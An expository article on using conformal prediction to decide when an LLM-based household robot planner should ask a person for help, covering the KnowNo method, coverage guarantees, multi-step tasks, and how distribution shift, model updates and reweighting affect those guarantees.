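# Conformal guarantees for robots that ask for help, under distribution shift and over long deployments

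## How a robot planner uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's scores into sets of answers that contain the right answer at a rate the user chooses in advance. The method dates from 1999. Roboticists first applied it to detecting faults and forecasting the paths of moving objects, and since 2023 they have also used it in planners that take instructions in ordinary language.

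The planner uses a large language model to pick the robot's next action based on the instruction and a description of the room. Language models sometimes pick a wrong action with high confidence, and people sometimes give instructions that fit more than one action. For example, "Place the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous if a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter, and the wrong guess could start a fire. A robot that asked about everything would avoid such mistakes but would be of little use. Conformal prediction provides a rule for when to act and when to ask, and guarantees that the robot will get at least a stated share of its tasks right, however good or bad the language model is.

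The guarantee requires new tasks to resemble the ones used to calibrate the rule. Over months in a home, this stops being true because the tasks, rooms, people and planner all change. Whether the guarantee can remain valid for that long depends on exactly what is guaranteed and which steps of the proof require this resemblance.

Suppose a household robot does ten tasks a day and its owner wants 85% of them done correctly. The target failure rate, usually written ε, is then 0.15, which allows an average of three failed tasks every two days.

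### Scores, threshold and prediction set

The method starts from any model that gives each candidate answer a number, such as a probability. It uses these numbers to compute a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the correct answer fits the model's prediction. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a probability of 0.95 gives a score of 0.05, and a probability of 0.10 gives a score of 0.90.

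Next, the user collects a calibration set of N labelled scenarios that the model has not trained on and that serve only to set a threshold. Each scenario yields one score. The user takes the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 scenarios and ε = 0.15, (N + 1)(1 − ε) is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so the threshold is the 341st smallest score.

The correct answer to a new task is not yet known, so the planner tests each candidate. It computes the score the candidate would have if it were correct, and keeps the candidate if that score does not exceed the threshold. The candidates it keeps form the prediction set. Coverage is the rate at which prediction sets contain the correct answer, and a miss is a set that does not contain it. This version of conformal prediction is called split conformal prediction because the data are split between training the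 model and calibrating it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes it as the most widely used version.

### Why the new score falls below the threshold

The proof needs one property of the data, exchangeability, which means that the order of the data carries no information, so the new case could just as well have been any of the calibration cases. Formally, a list of random quantities is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Independent draws from one fixed distribution ("i.i.d." draws) are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck without replacement, although they are not independent. A diary of household tasks in which later tasks tend to be harder is not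 exchangeable.

The score of the new task's correct answer and the 400 calibration scores make 401 numbers. If they are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 401 ranks. The prediction set contains the correct answer exactly when the new score is at or below the threshold, which is the 341st smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when the new score is among the lowest 341 of the 401, so the probability of coverage is 341/401, or about 0.8504.

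In general the probability is k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε because k is rounded up. If there are no ties, it exceeds 1 − ε by at most 1/(N + 1), so the sets are hardly larger than necessary. The guarantee also holds for very small calibration sets, but it can be trivial. With five scenarios and ε = 0.15, k is 6, which is more than the number of scores, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains every candidate. A finite threshold at this ε requires at least six scenarios.

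The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A poor model gives low probabilities to correct answers, which raises the calibration scores and therefore the threshold, so the prediction sets grow until they contain the correct answer at the target rate. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are pure noise. The sets are then random samples of the possible answers, just large enough to reach the target rate. A robot with a bad model therefore asks many questions.

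### KnowNo: one decision

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) at Princeton University and Google DeepMind turned this into KnowNo, a procedure for robots.

The robot first needs a short list of candidate actions. The language model gets a prompt with the instruction, the objects in view and a few examples from other scenes, and it generates four different possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", so that a correct choice exists even when all four are wrong. It then shuffles the options, labels them A to E, and prompts the model to choose the correct letter. The model's probabilities for the five letters serve as its confidence in the five options.

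The planner uses the probabilities of letters because the probability a language model assigns to a whole sentence, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", depends heavily on the sentence's length. Ren and colleagues compared the two in a simulation where the instructions were vague about numbers ("a few blocks") and ε was 0.15. The robot asked for help in 79% of cases with letter probabilities and in all cases with sentence probabilities. Both versions have the same coverage guarantee, but the letter probabilities separate right options from wrong ones better.

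Calibration then follows the procedure above, using one minus the probability of the correct letter as the score. During use, if the prediction set has exactly one member, the robot carries out that action. Otherwise it shows the set to a person, who picks the right option, or stops the robot if the right option is not there.

Suppose the household robot's threshold is 0.68, so an action needs a probability of at least 0.32 to enter the set. The owner asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the model assigns 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.30 to the metal bowl and 0.05 to each of the other three options. Only the plastic bowl enters the set, so the robot acts without asking. With a threshold of 0.80, an action would need a probability of only 0.20, so both bowls would enter the set and the robot would ask which one the owner means.

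Coverage leads to task success because the person helps the robot choose. If the set contains the right action, the robot either does it because it is the only member, or asks the person, who points to it. The robot can therefore fail only when the set misses the right action. If that set has several members, the person notices that none is right and stops the robot, but if it has only one, the robot does the wrong thing without asking, so the error is harder to notice.

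Some requests have more than one right answer, such as "bring me a soda" when a Coke and a Sprite are on the table. For these requests, Ren and colleagues calibrate with the acceptable option that the model rates highest, and the guarantee becomes that the prediction set contains this option.

### Tasks with several steps

Many household tasks take more than one decision. Calibrating a threshold on single decisions and applying it at every step fails for two reasons. First, what the robot sees at the second step depends partly on what it did at the first, so the steps are not exchangeable. Second, the success rate per step does not determine the success rate per task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two steps each succeed half the time, depending on the same coin toss. If both succeed on heads, the whole task succeeds half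 the time; if one needs heads and the other tails, the task never succeeds. Multiplying the two rates gives a quarter, which is wrong in both cases. For the household robot, two steps with 85% coverage each could give anywhere from 70% to 85% coverage for the whole task.

Ren and colleagues solve this by treating a whole task as a single data point. Each calibration example is a sequence containing the situation at each step, assuming all earlier steps went correctly, and the correct action for that situation. The sequence's confidence is the lowest probability that the model gave to the correct action at any step. If the correct actions of a three-step task got 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35, the sequence has confidence 0.35 and a score of 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The threshold comes from the sorted scores of 400 such sequences, as before.

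During a task, the robot meets the steps one at a time, so it cannot compute the score of the whole sequence in advance. But that score is the lowest of the scores for the individual actions, so the correct sequence passes the whole-task threshold exactly when each of its actions passes the same threshold. The robot can therefore use that threshold to build an ordinary prediction set at each step, and act or ask as usual. Together, these sets cover the correct sequence as often as the whole-task set would. The guarantee requires only that whole tasks be exchangeable with each other, so the steps within a task may depend on one another in any way.

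The guarantee holds even though the calibration sequences follow only the correct path and contain none of the situations a robot faces after a mistake. As long as each prediction set contains the right action, the robot takes that action, alone or with help, and stays on the path that the calibration data describe. The first time a set lacks the right action, the robot leaves this path and the task counts as a failure. The threshold limits how often this first miss occurs, and later mistakes in the same task do not add to the number of failed tasks.

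The threshold reflects the hardest step of each calibration task, but the robot applies it to the easy steps too. Longer tasks tend to contain at least one step on which the model is unsure, so they tend to raise the threshold and make the robot ask more questions throughout. Some earlier conformal methods in robotics had guarantees that held only on average over the steps, while others split the allowed failure rate among the steps and became very cautious.

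### Two guarantees, and the one an owner needs

The rank argument gives a probability over random draws of both the calibration set and the new task, which statisticians call a marginal guarantee. A robot's owner, however, calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for hundreds of tasks.

Suppose a manufacturer calibrates a thousand robots, each on its own 400 scenarios, and sets each robot's threshold to its 341st smallest score. Average coverage across the robots is just above 0.85, as the marginal guarantee requires, but coverage varies from robot to robot with a standard deviation of about 0.018. About 480 robots have coverage below 0.85 and stay below it for as long as they keep their thresholds. About 16 have coverage of 0.81 or lower.

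The guarantee for the calibration set actually drawn goes back to *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012). The idea is to replace each calibration score with the share of all possible tasks that score no higher. If the tasks are independent draws from one distribution, these shares behave like N random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The coverage of a threshold is the share of tasks that score no higher than the threshold. Setting the threshold at the k-th smallest calibration score therefore gives a coverage that behaves like the k-th smallest of the N random numbers, which follows a Beta(k, N + 1 − k) distribution.

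KnowNo uses this as follows. The user picks a small δ, the risk of an unlucky calibration set that he is willing to run, and calibrates at a stricter level ε̂ instead of ε. Write v for (N + 1)ε̂, rounded down. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set,

coverage ≥ the δ-quantile of Beta(N + 1 − v, v).

The user chooses the largest ε̂ for which this quantile is at least 1 − ε. Ren and colleagues used N = 400 and δ = 0.01, and the same values suit the household robot.

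For a target coverage of 0.85 and 400 calibration scores, v = 44 makes the threshold the 357th smallest score, since 401 − 44 = 357. Its coverage falls below 0.85 only if at most 43 scores lie above the true 85% point of the score distribution; the expected number is 60. By the binomial formula, the chance of 43 or fewer is about 0.8%. With v = 45 the chance of falling short is about 1.3%, which is too high. So v = 44, the calibration level is 44/401, or roughly 0.11, instead of 0.15, and the threshold moves from the 341st to the 357th smallest score.

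| | Marginal guarantee | Guarantee for the set drawn (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration level | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Threshold, out of 400 scores | 341st smallest | 357th smallest |
| Average coverage | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Expected misses in ten tasks | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Chance that this robot's coverage is below 0.85 | about 48% | about 0.8% |

The robot asks its owner more questions under the guarantee in the second column, because the higher threshold lets more options into the prediction sets. In the example of the two bowls, raising the threshold from 0.68 to 0.80 made the robot ask instead of act. A cruder formula of Vovk's, which doesn't require Beta tables, would lead to still more questions, because it puts the calibration level at 0.074 and the average coverage near 0.93. The second guarantee also requires more calibration data. At this target and confidence, it takes at least 29 scenarios,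 compared with six for the marginal guarantee.

Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this guarantee also requires more than exchangeability, which is enough for the marginal guarantee. The quantiles of the calibration scores must approach the true quantiles as data accumulate, and they may not if the data are exchangeable but not independent.

Neither guarantee applies to each kind of task separately. Suppose that 15% of the requests come from a grandparent whose phrasing the model does not understand. The robot could miss on all of those requests and none of the others, and coverage would still be 85%. Vovk proved that, when no exact input ever recurs, sets that guarantee the target for every possible input must in general be too large to be useful. The robot can still meet the target within each of a few groups that the owner names in advance, such as the members of the family, by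 using a separate threshold for each group, but each group then needs its own calibration set.

### What the experiments found

Ren and colleagues ran their experiments with PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, and current models are far stronger. The help rate (the share of decisions or tasks on which the robot asks for help) depends on the model, although the guarantee does not.

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls according to instructions that were vague in one of three ways, with a target of 0.85 and 200 trials for each type. KnowNo stayed closer to the target than the other methods tested. Its help rate was 18% when the object's name was vague ("receptacle" for bowl), 69% when the position was vague ("next to"), and 79% when the number was vague.

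In a test of the multi-step method, a real robot arm sorted three toy food items by a person's likes and dislikes. The target success rate was 75%, and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. It asked for help in 92% of the trials and on 58% of the steps.

| Test on a real robot | Target | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
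| Sorting food, never asking | none | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Office kitchen, KnowNo | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Office kitchen, never asking | none | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0 |

The sorting result agrees with the theory but does not test it severely, because with 50 trials chance alone moves the observed rate by about six percentage points either way. The help rate is high because the researchers built ambiguity into the task. The prompt revealed only some of the person's preferences, so the robot had no way of knowing the answer for many items. The help rate is more informative when compared with that of a simpler rule, which treats the model's probabilities as accurate and adds options from most to least probable until their total passes the target. At the same nominal target, that rule asked for help on 87% of the steps.

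A swap of language models shows the trade between quality and questions quite directly. With GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias towards certain letters, KnowNo still produced correct plans in 87% of the kitchen scenarios against a target of 85%. The help rate rose from 67% to 86%. (The researchers did not run this version on the robot.)

Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single decisions (14 seconds each) and about four hours for multi-step tasks (36 seconds each). This was quick, but it doesn't include time to collect real requests, because a program generated the scenarios by sampling from a list of objects, goals and phrasings. A household robot that received ten requests a day would need 40 days to collect 400 for calibration.

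Later planners kept the calibration step but changed other parts of the method. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) has the language model look up similar past cases with written reasoning and explain its options before it scores them. This lowers the nonconformity scores of correct answers, so the robot asks fewer needless questions. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends the method to teams. The robots choose in turn, each with its own prediction set, so the user can see which one needs help. The guaranteed success rate still applies to the team's whole mission.

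### What the promise assumes

If the set contains the right action, the robot will complete the task only under several conditions, which Ren and colleagues state. Each of these conditions is harder to meet in a real home.

The method assumes that the robot's skills work, because the guarantee covers only the choice of action. In the kitchen test, 87% of the plans were correct, which met the target of 85%, but the robot's physical actions succeeded only about 86% of the time, and it completed 76% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues make the same assumption for their teams.

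The language model also needs an accurate text description of the scene. In the sorting experiment, the object detector often confused dark toys such as the peanut butter and the meat patty. The researchers changed the scenarios so that these items did not appear together, which a family cannot do in its kitchen.

The guarantee also depends on the person answering truthfully, picking the right option whenever it is in the set, and stopping the robot when it is not. When several options are acceptable in a multi-step task, the proof requires the person to choose the one the model ranked highest, so KnowNo lists the options in that order.

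The mathematics depends on the last condition, that the calibration scenarios and all later tasks are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which here covers the rooms, the instructions and what people mean by them. The method of computing scores must also stay fixed, so the language model and its prompt cannot change after calibration. The distribution can be unknown and have any shape, but tasks in the sixth month must come from the same distribution as the 400 calibration scenarios.

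## Identify which assumption the deployment breaks

After calibration the threshold is fixed, so coverage is the share of new tasks whose correct action scores at or below it. Distribution shift is any difference between the processes that produce the calibration data and the deployment data. A shift lowers coverage only if it pushes scores of correct actions over the threshold. Many changes in a home do not do this, and some lower the scores.

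The score of a correct action depends on the input (the instruction and the scene), on which action is right for that input, and on the model and prompt that turn the input into probabilities. A change in the inputs alone is called covariate shift, and a change in the right answer to the same input is called concept shift. Covariate shift leaves traces in the robot's log, but concept shift leaves none until somebody notices a mistake. Reweighting old calibration data can correct for covariate shift but not for concept shift.

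| Source of drift | What changes | Scores of correct actions | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task types | Inputs | A group of high scores grows | Misses cluster in one type of task |
| Longer tasks | Inputs | The worst step's score rises | More failures per task, though single steps look as good as before |
| New rooms and objects | Inputs | Usually rise | More questions, or confident mistakes |
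| New wording | Inputs | Rise or fall | A different help rate for one person's requests |
| New preferences | Right answers | Jump for the affected requests | The robot asks as often as before, and people correct it afterwards |
| Updated language model | Scoring | All can move, in either direction | Sometimes a jump in the help rate on the day of the update, sometimes almost nothing |
| Users who adapt to the robot | Inputs | Rise or fall | Requests change after questions or mistakes |

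### New tasks, longer tasks and new surroundings

Suppose 90% of the household robot's tasks at calibration are familiar kitchen tasks, with coverage of 0.92, and 10% are laundry, which is new to it, with coverage of 0.55. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.883, above the target of 0.85. Over the next few months the family gives the robot more laundry, until laundry makes up 40% of its tasks. Overall coverage falls to 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.772, and the robot fails about 2.3 tasks a day instead of 1.2.

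Only the mixture of tasks has changed, and the robot is no worse at either kind. Coverage falls by 0.0037 for every percentage point that laundry gains, so it drops below the target when laundry reaches about 19% of tasks. A separate threshold for laundry would have prevented this, but the calibration data included too few laundry tasks to set one.

The same thing happens with real data. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) calibrates image classifiers at a target of 0.95 on 26 domains and tests them in 100 environments. Standard conformal prediction fell short of the target in a significant number of those environments. The evidence for kitchen robots is less direct. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, is more complex than the 300 tasks in KnowNo's kitchen test, and KnowNo and several rival methods performed much worse on it. The metrics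 in the two experiments are not directly comparable, so the result shows that harder tasks exist but doesn't measure how much coverage an old threshold would lose on them.

Longer tasks also reduce coverage. Suppose that at each step, if all has gone well so far, the prediction set has a 3% chance of missing the right action. Coverage is then 0.97⁵, or about 0.86, for a five-step task and 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, for a ten-step task. A robot calibrated on five-step tasks to a target of 0.85 would fall well short on a ten-step task, such as clearing the table and loading the dishwasher. To reach 0.85 over ten steps, it would need to miss only 1.6% of the time at each step. An owner who checks steps individually would not notice the drop, because the miss rate per step is still 3%.

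New rooms, objects and wording affect the scores by changing the model's confidence. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) studies this in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements without a menu of options. A small network computes a risk score from the model's internal state, and a conformal threshold on this score triggers an alarm. Clutter, unfamiliar objects, different lighting and reworded instructions can shift the risk scores, which makes thresholds calibrated without such changes unreliable. On a real robot arm with one of the models, the alarm had an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missed failures and false alarms) of 0.41, while an alarm that always went off would have had 0.73. Adding altered scenes and instructions to both the training and the calibration data raised the alarm's score to 0.54. These results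 measure alarm quality rather than coverage, so they do not show how far a prediction set's coverage would fall below its target.

High scores don't always lead the robot to ask more questions. The household robot's prediction set includes only options with a probability of at least 0.32. If an unfamiliar room makes the model spread its probability evenly over five options, each gets 0.20 and the set is empty. The robot then asks for help, the person finds no right option and stops it, and the task fails safely. But if the model confidently mistakes a glass vase for a drinking glass, the set contains only that wrong option and the robot acts without asking. The set misses the right option in both cases, but only the first case raises the help rate.

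### When the right answer changes

A family that used to put its mugs in the dishwasher buys handmade ones and wants them washed by hand. The instruction is still "clean the mugs", and the scene description still lists mugs on the table, so the model still gives 0.90 to the dishwasher and 0.06 to washing by hand. The correct action's score has risen from 0.10 to 0.94, above the threshold of 0.68. The prediction set still contains only the dishwasher, so the robot loads the handmade mugs without asking.

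If this request makes up 5% of the tasks and the robot always covered it before, coverage drops by five percentage points, for example from 0.89 to 0.84. The probabilities, prediction sets and help rate stay the same, so no analysis of the robot's inputs and outputs could reveal the change, and the robot can detect it only if someone reports that the answer was wrong.

Whether a change is in the inputs or in the right answers depends on what the input contains. If somebody adds "the family washes its mugs by hand" to the robot's prompt, the new preference becomes part of the input, and the model has a chance to respond to it. In the food-sorting experiment of Ren and colleagues, the prompt mentioned some preferences and left out others, so a changed preference would have appeared in the input only if the prompt mentioned it and someone updated the prompt.

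### A new model under an old threshold

An update to the language model changes the scores even if the home, the family and their wishes stay the same. Suppose the old model gives the plastic bowl 0.50, the metal bowl 0.35 and each of the other three options 0.05, and the owner wants the metal bowl. Both bowls pass the 0.32 threshold, so the robot asks and gets the right answer. The new model ranks the options in the same order but spreads its probabilities more evenly, as if its temperature had been doubled. The plastic bowl now gets 0.36 and the metal bowl 0.30. Only the plastic bowl enters the set, so the robot takes it without asking.

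The two models in this example always rank the same option first, so a standard accuracy test would find no difference between them. This is one way coverage can collapse before accuracy does, a pattern that *Continual Calibration* (2026) reports in language models that developers fine-tune repeatedly. It proposes keeping a small set of labelled examples for each task and refitting the threshold after every update. Changing the settings a model runs with can have the same effect as changing the model, and *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) works out which guarantees remain in that case.

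Even adding options to the robot's menu can break the assumption behind the guarantee. The probabilities of all options add up to one, so a new option lowers the probabilities of the others. If a new skill receives 0.25, an old option that had 0.40 drops to 0.30 and leaves the prediction set, although neither the model nor the scene has changed. *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary* (2026) measured this effect in models that label every pixel of an image. Reusing the old threshold with a longer list of labels gave four of the five models error rates of 12.8% to 17.1%, against a target of 10%. The fifth model's prediction sets were too large, with 8.80 labels per pixel on one benchmark where 5.28 would have sufficed. A robot with that problem would meet its error target but ask far too many questions.

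The size of the prediction sets was a poor warning sign. For one model, the average set grew from 1.91 to 2.16 labels per pixel, but meeting the target would have taken 3.47. So if the help rate rises slightly after an update, the owner can't conclude that the robot has compensated for the update.

The robot's behavior can also change while its coverage holds. In *Coverage Hides Churn*, Sharma (2026) added labels to image classifiers and recalibrated them. This preserved the coverage guarantee, but at least one decision about an old label changed on 53% to 90% of new images. The family may find that the robot now asks for help with some things it used to do alone and no longer asks about others, even though its average success rate is the same.

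*Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026) proves, under certain conditions on the scores, that when a model is updated and the old threshold is reused, coverage is at least the target minus one error term for the old model and one for the new. Each term grows with the square root of that model's training error, so the bound guarantees that little coverage is lost if both models are close to ideal. But an owner who downloads an update from a manufacturer has no way of computing the bound.

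### People who adapt to the robot

A robot's questions also change what people ask for, which can raise or lower coverage. After the robot asks "which bowl?" for the third time, the owner starts to say "the plastic bowl". The correct actions then get higher probabilities, so the scores fall and coverage rises. The owner may also take over the jobs the robot asks about and leave it only the easy ones, which can raise coverage too. But he may come to trust the robot and give it harder jobs, and then coverage can fall.

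This drift differs from the others because the threshold is one of its causes. A new threshold changes how often the robot asks, which changes the requests and therefore the scores the threshold was supposed to fit. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) models such reactions as functions that alter the inputs, and considers sequences of alterations that converge. If a family's habits settle in this way, calibration data from before the robot arrived will be misleading, but data from after the first few weeks should be usable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out a similar loop, in which the robot updates its control policy in response to calibration and the new policy can change future scores.

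### How much coverage a shift can cost

Since coverage is the probability of a single event, it can fall by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Write P for the distribution of tasks at calibration and Q for the distribution in deployment. Then

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A,

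coverage under Q ≥ coverage under P − TV(P, Q).

In the laundry example, the two distributions differ most on the event "the task is laundry", which has probability 0.1 under P and 0.4 under Q. Their total variation distance is therefore 0.3, so the bound allows coverage to fall from 0.883 to 0.583. Coverage actually fell to 0.772, a loss of 0.111.

The loss in coverage is smaller than the bound because the bound allows for the worst case, in which the robot covered all the kitchen tasks that disappeared and misses all the laundry tasks that replaced them. Actual coverage was 0.92 on those kitchen tasks and is 0.55 on the laundry tasks, a drop of 0.37. The shift replaced 30% of the tasks, so overall coverage fell by 0.3 × 0.37 = 0.111.

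Often the gap between the bound and the real loss is even wider. If the family replaces all its white mugs with blue ones, the calibration data contain none of the new mug scenes. The distance between the old and new mug scenes is then 1, the largest possible, and the bound guarantees nothing for those tasks. But a mug's colour hardly affects a language model, so the scores may be almost the same. Coverage depends only on the scores, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the distance between two distributions of scores is never larger than the distance between the distributions of the data behind them. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a bound based on scores that also applies when the calibration data themselves drift. For each calibration score, it takes the distance between the distribution of the full list of scores and the distribution of the same list with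 that score and the new one swapped, then averages these distances.

Coverage depends only on the probability that the score is at most *t*, for each threshold *t*. The loss of coverage can therefore be bounded by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest change in any of these probabilities. According to *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026), this distance is often much smaller than the total variation distance and generally gives a tighter bound. It also seems to be a better guide to how much coverage is actually lost. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a COVID-19 case study, the tasks on which coverage failed catastrophically had distances of 0.68 to 0.96 between their old and new scores.

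In a test reported in *C-GRPO* (2026), coverage stayed well above the total variation bound even when a language model calibrated on school mathematics had to answer difficult science questions. This agrees with the argument above, but it doesn't make the bound much more useful to a robot's owner. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that estimating the distance is impractical without knowing the probability densities. The laundry example was easy because the mixture was known and nothing else had changed. Nobody could supply the distance for a renovated kitchen. The scores of correct actions would give a better estimate, but getting them requires labels.

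### Tasks, episodes and homes

KnowNo treats the whole task, or episode, as the exchangeable unit because the steps within a task depend on one another. A manufacturer who calibrates in many homes faces the same problem between tasks, because tasks from the same home resemble each other.

Suppose the manufacturer collects 20 scenarios in each of 20 homes, pools all 400 and sets a single threshold. Coverage is 0.95 in half of the homes and 0.75 in the other half, which have more people and clutter. The average is 0.85, as the manufacturer promised, but a family in one of the cluttered homes that gives the robot ten tasks a day will continue to see an average of 2.5 failures a day. Pooled calibration guarantees average coverage across homes, which is useful to the manufacturer, but it doesn't guarantee that coverage in any particular home.

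A task from a new home is also not exchangeable with the 400 pooled scenarios, because each of those shares its home with 19 others and the new task shares its home with none. The rank argument still works with one scenario from each home, if the new home is exchangeable with the calibration homes. That leaves 20 scores, and the threshold is the 18th smallest. If homes differ greatly from each other, the other 380 scenarios add little information about the next home. The stricter 99% guarantee needs at least 29 data points, so it would require at least 29 homes.

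The manufacturer can protect individual families by treating each home as one data point. It finds the threshold that gives 85% coverage in each calibration home, then uses a high quantile of these thresholds. This guarantees at least 85% coverage in most homes, but the robot will ask needless questions in the tidy ones. Alternatively, the robot can be calibrated in the home where it will work. Ren and colleagues envisage this for future robots, which would gather the data by interacting with a user who reveals what he really wants. The guarantee then applies to that home, but only to tasks like those in the weeks when the robot collected its data, so data collected in winter would not cover work in the garden.

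### What tests on shifted tasks have measured

*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) provides a controlled comparison of the same navigation method with and without a shift. Its simulated robots follow instructions such as "enter the second door" through scans of real buildings. At every step, the robot chooses a neighbouring position or stops. Like KnowNo, ENCP calibrates with the worst step of each episode, here a route, but it first adjusts each step's score for the model's confidence.

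Feliren and colleagues first split routes at random into calibration and test routes, which makes them exchangeable. Across 300 such splits, the average share of routes with every step covered was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. They then calibrated in buildings the navigation models had seen in training and tested in new ones. Coverage of whole routes fell below the target in five of six combinations of model and dataset. The method was the same, so the shift must account for the difference. The models were probably more confident and more often right in the training buildings, which would have made the threshold too low for new ones. A manufacturer would make the same mistake by calibrating a robot in the model homes where it was trained.

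The average share of covered steps within a route, however, stayed above the 90% target in the new buildings, at 94% to 99% on the main dataset. This measure is easier to satisfy than the count of fully covered routes, because a ten-step route with one miss counts as 90% in the average but as a failure in the count. Calibration on pooled steps averaged only 85% to 89%. ENCP achieved its higher coverage with larger sets, which contained 3.6 to 6.7 actions on average instead of 2.4 to 3.2.

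A shift can also be harmless. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) fine-tuned a small language model so that more of its prediction sets would have a single member. The model planned missions in a simulated grid with keys, balls, boxes and doors, and the target was 0.95. They then tested the model with the same threshold on 80 missions in a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars.

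| | Familiar missions | Shifted missions |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, CoFineLLM | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Coverage, ordinary fine-tuning | 98.7% | 95.1% |
| Steps with help, CoFineLLM | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| Steps with help, ordinary fine-tuning | 12.7% | 11.7% |
| Missions without any help, CoFineLLM | 49.8% | 71.7% |

Coverage held in both cases, but there are reasons not to expect this in general. The objects were new, but the four kinds of mission and the six possible actions were the same. The new grid had 15 cells instead of 36, so the missions were probably shorter, and the model completed more of them without help. Most importantly, coverage on familiar missions was almost four points above the target, so the model with ordinary fine-tuning could lose 3.6 points and still meet the target. With 80 missions, chance alone moves the result by about two points. A real wheeled robot with an arm also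 carried out such plans, but the coverage figures refer to the plans and not to what the robot physically did.

Vision-language-action robots can use conformal thresholds to decide when to raise an alarm or ask for help. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, tested such thresholds on a real arm in a toy kitchen. One threshold, calibrated to catch at least 80% of the steps on which the robot needed help, caught 81.8% under the original conditions and 74.8% when they moved the objects or introduced new ones. When they used whole episodes instead of steps, the share of failed episodes caught fell from 77% to 67%. The results varied by several points between repetitions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Asking for help more often would not easily solve this, because more than half of the requests were already unnecessary.

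*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports similar results from a larger set of simulated tests. In 14 runs, the researchers certified, with 90% confidence, both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures detected in time. On tasks like those used for calibration, both bounds held in every certified run. On new tasks, the false-alarm bound held in 40% to 86% of runs, depending on how strict it was, and the detection bound held in 57% to 90%. *SAFE* (2025), which presents an earlier failure detector, also had to use thresholds from seen tasks on unseen ones, and warns that the detector's false-alarm rate may therefore deviate from the target.

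Other researchers restrict their claims accordingly. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) calibrates an upper bound on how far a robot's proposed movement would deviate from an expert's. With a target of 0.90, the bound held for 0.900 of the movements in held-out demonstrations from the same source. The score also helped a real robot arm choose better movements under altered lighting, camera angles and clutter, but the paper claims no coverage guarantee under those conditions.

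## Reweight old calibration data when the change can be measured

The household robot's calibration set contained 360 kitchen tasks and 40 laundry tasks, so 10% were laundry, but laundry now makes up 40% of the family's requests. The old scenarios are still correct examples of each kind of task, and only their proportions are wrong. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction, which corrects the proportions without new labels.

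### The weighted threshold

Each calibration scenario gets a weight, which is the probability of its input in deployment divided by its probability at calibration. A kitchen task gets 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and a laundry task gets 0.4/0.1 = 4. The new task gets a weight by the same rule. Scenario i then has the share

p_i = w_i / (w_1 + … + w_N + w_new),

and the new task has the share that is left over. The threshold is the smallest score at which the scenarios scoring no higher have shares that add up to at least 1 − ε. Since nobody knows the new task's score yet, the method treats it as infinite, so its share never helps to reach the target. If all weights are equal, this gives the ordinary rule and the 341st smallest score.

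In the example, the calibration weights add up to 360 × 0.67 + 40 × 4 = 400. If the new task is a laundry task, it adds 4 to the total, and at most 56.6 of the calibration weight may lie above the threshold. About 91 lies above the old threshold, so the threshold has to rise. Suppose it rises until coverage is about 0.95 on kitchen tasks and 0.70 on laundry tasks. Overall coverage is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.85, which meets the target, although the robot still misses on 30% of laundry tasks.

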